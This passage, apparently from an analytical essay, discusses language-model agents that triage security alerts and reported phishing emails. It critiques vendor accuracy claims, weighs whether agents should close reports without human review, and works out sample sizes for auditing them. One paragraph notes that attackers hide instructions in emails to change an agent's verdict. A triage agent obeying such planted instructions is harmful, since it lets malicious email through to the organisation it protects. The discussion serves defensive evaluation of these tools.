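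Evidence on long-term fatigue comes from analysts' own accounts. In a 2022 study of analysts' views on security alarms, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report that checking alarms is tedious and can lead to burnout and eventually desensitisation. They also found that most so-called false positives were benign triggers. A language model that quickly explains why a benign trigger fired could save some of this effort, even if it makes no decisions.

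### What a hedge costs

When the model hedges, the analyst still has to decide, and has to read the model's discussion as well as the alert. In the eSentire trial, GPT-4's replies averaged 161 words and the analysts' queries averaged 25.

The Companion's uncertain drafts were still useful because they included evidence. Analysts reused much of the text and added the verdict themselves. They have less work to do when an uncertain draft specifies which fact is missing or includes the relevant logs than when it only lists possibilities.

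Forcing the Companion to choose would also have caused errors. If it had called all 40 uncertain tickets benign, it would have agreed with the analysts on 26 but dismissed two that they closed as malicious. If it had called them all malicious, it would have added at least 26 false alarms.

### Results from phishing-triage agents

Microsoft sells an agent that reads the emails employees report as phishing and decides which are malicious. Microsoft says the agent makes triage 78% faster and verdicts 77% more accurate. Microsoft also says the agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts and that analysts who had it spent 53% more time investigating real threats.

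These figures are the vendor's and come from a randomised trial that compared analysts with and without the agent. Random assignment is a strength because it stops analysts from choosing which cases to give the tool, but the headline numbers are harder to interpret.

If "77% more accurate" means that the share of correct verdicts rose by 77%, the analysts without the agent were right at most 56.5% of the time, since 56.5% multiplied by 1.77 is 100%. That would be a poor result for a working SOC, so the task may have been unusually hard or rushed. Similarly, if both groups had the same emails and the group with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious ones, the other group found at most about 15% of them. The 6.5 figure would be easier to believe if it compared malicious emails found per minute of work, and it would then measure speed as much as detection.

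The trial also tested people working with the agent. It does not show how often the agent would be wrong if nobody read its verdicts.

Microsoft has since renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it to some alerts about user accounts and cloud services. Those additions are in preview, and the published gains are for phishing.

### Whether an agent should close reports unaided

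Microsoft already offers an agent that, according to its *Security Alert Triage Agent* listing, autonomously classifies and resolves alerts, explains each decision and learns from analysts' feedback.

The main argument for automating the response to alerts is their volume. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the company had already automated part of its response to impossible-travel alerts, the same kind that Layman and Roden used. Managers in those interviews considered automation essential because people cannot review everything. Leaving an alert in a queue for days can do as much harm as having an agent wrongly close it.

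Human reviewers also miss attacks. Participants in the false-alarm experiment failed to escalate between a fifth and a third of the real attacks on average, even with a written guide. They were not experienced analysts, but many SOCs give this work to junior staff. An agent that missed fewer attacks than the people it replaced would be an improvement.

When an agent wrongly escalates an email, an analyst sees the mistake and can correct it, but nobody checks the emails it closes, so it gets no feedback when it wrongly closes one. A system that learns from analysts' corrections would therefore learn mostly to raise fewer false alarms, which could make it miss more phishing emails.

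Attackers can also hide instructions in the emails an agent reads to try to change its verdict. Several practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed raised this danger without prompting. It is unclear who is responsible if an agent lets ransomware through. One security chief asked whether it would be the analyst, the manager, the vendor or the chief, and expected customers to care little about the technology.

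Analysts agreed with all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. This is encouraging, but 38 cases would be too few to justify automatic closing even if an independent check confirmed every verdict. An agent that was wrong about 7% of its benign verdicts would still have a 6% chance of getting 38 right in a row.

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels of AI autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The level depends on the task's complexity and risk and on how much the team trusts the system. They illustrate the framework in a simulated SOC, so it remains a proposal.

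A team could let an agent close only one well-understood type of report, while people check a random sample of what it closes. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the closed reports are phishing, they would need to check about 300 and find no phishing. If they found any, they would need a larger sample to make the same claim.
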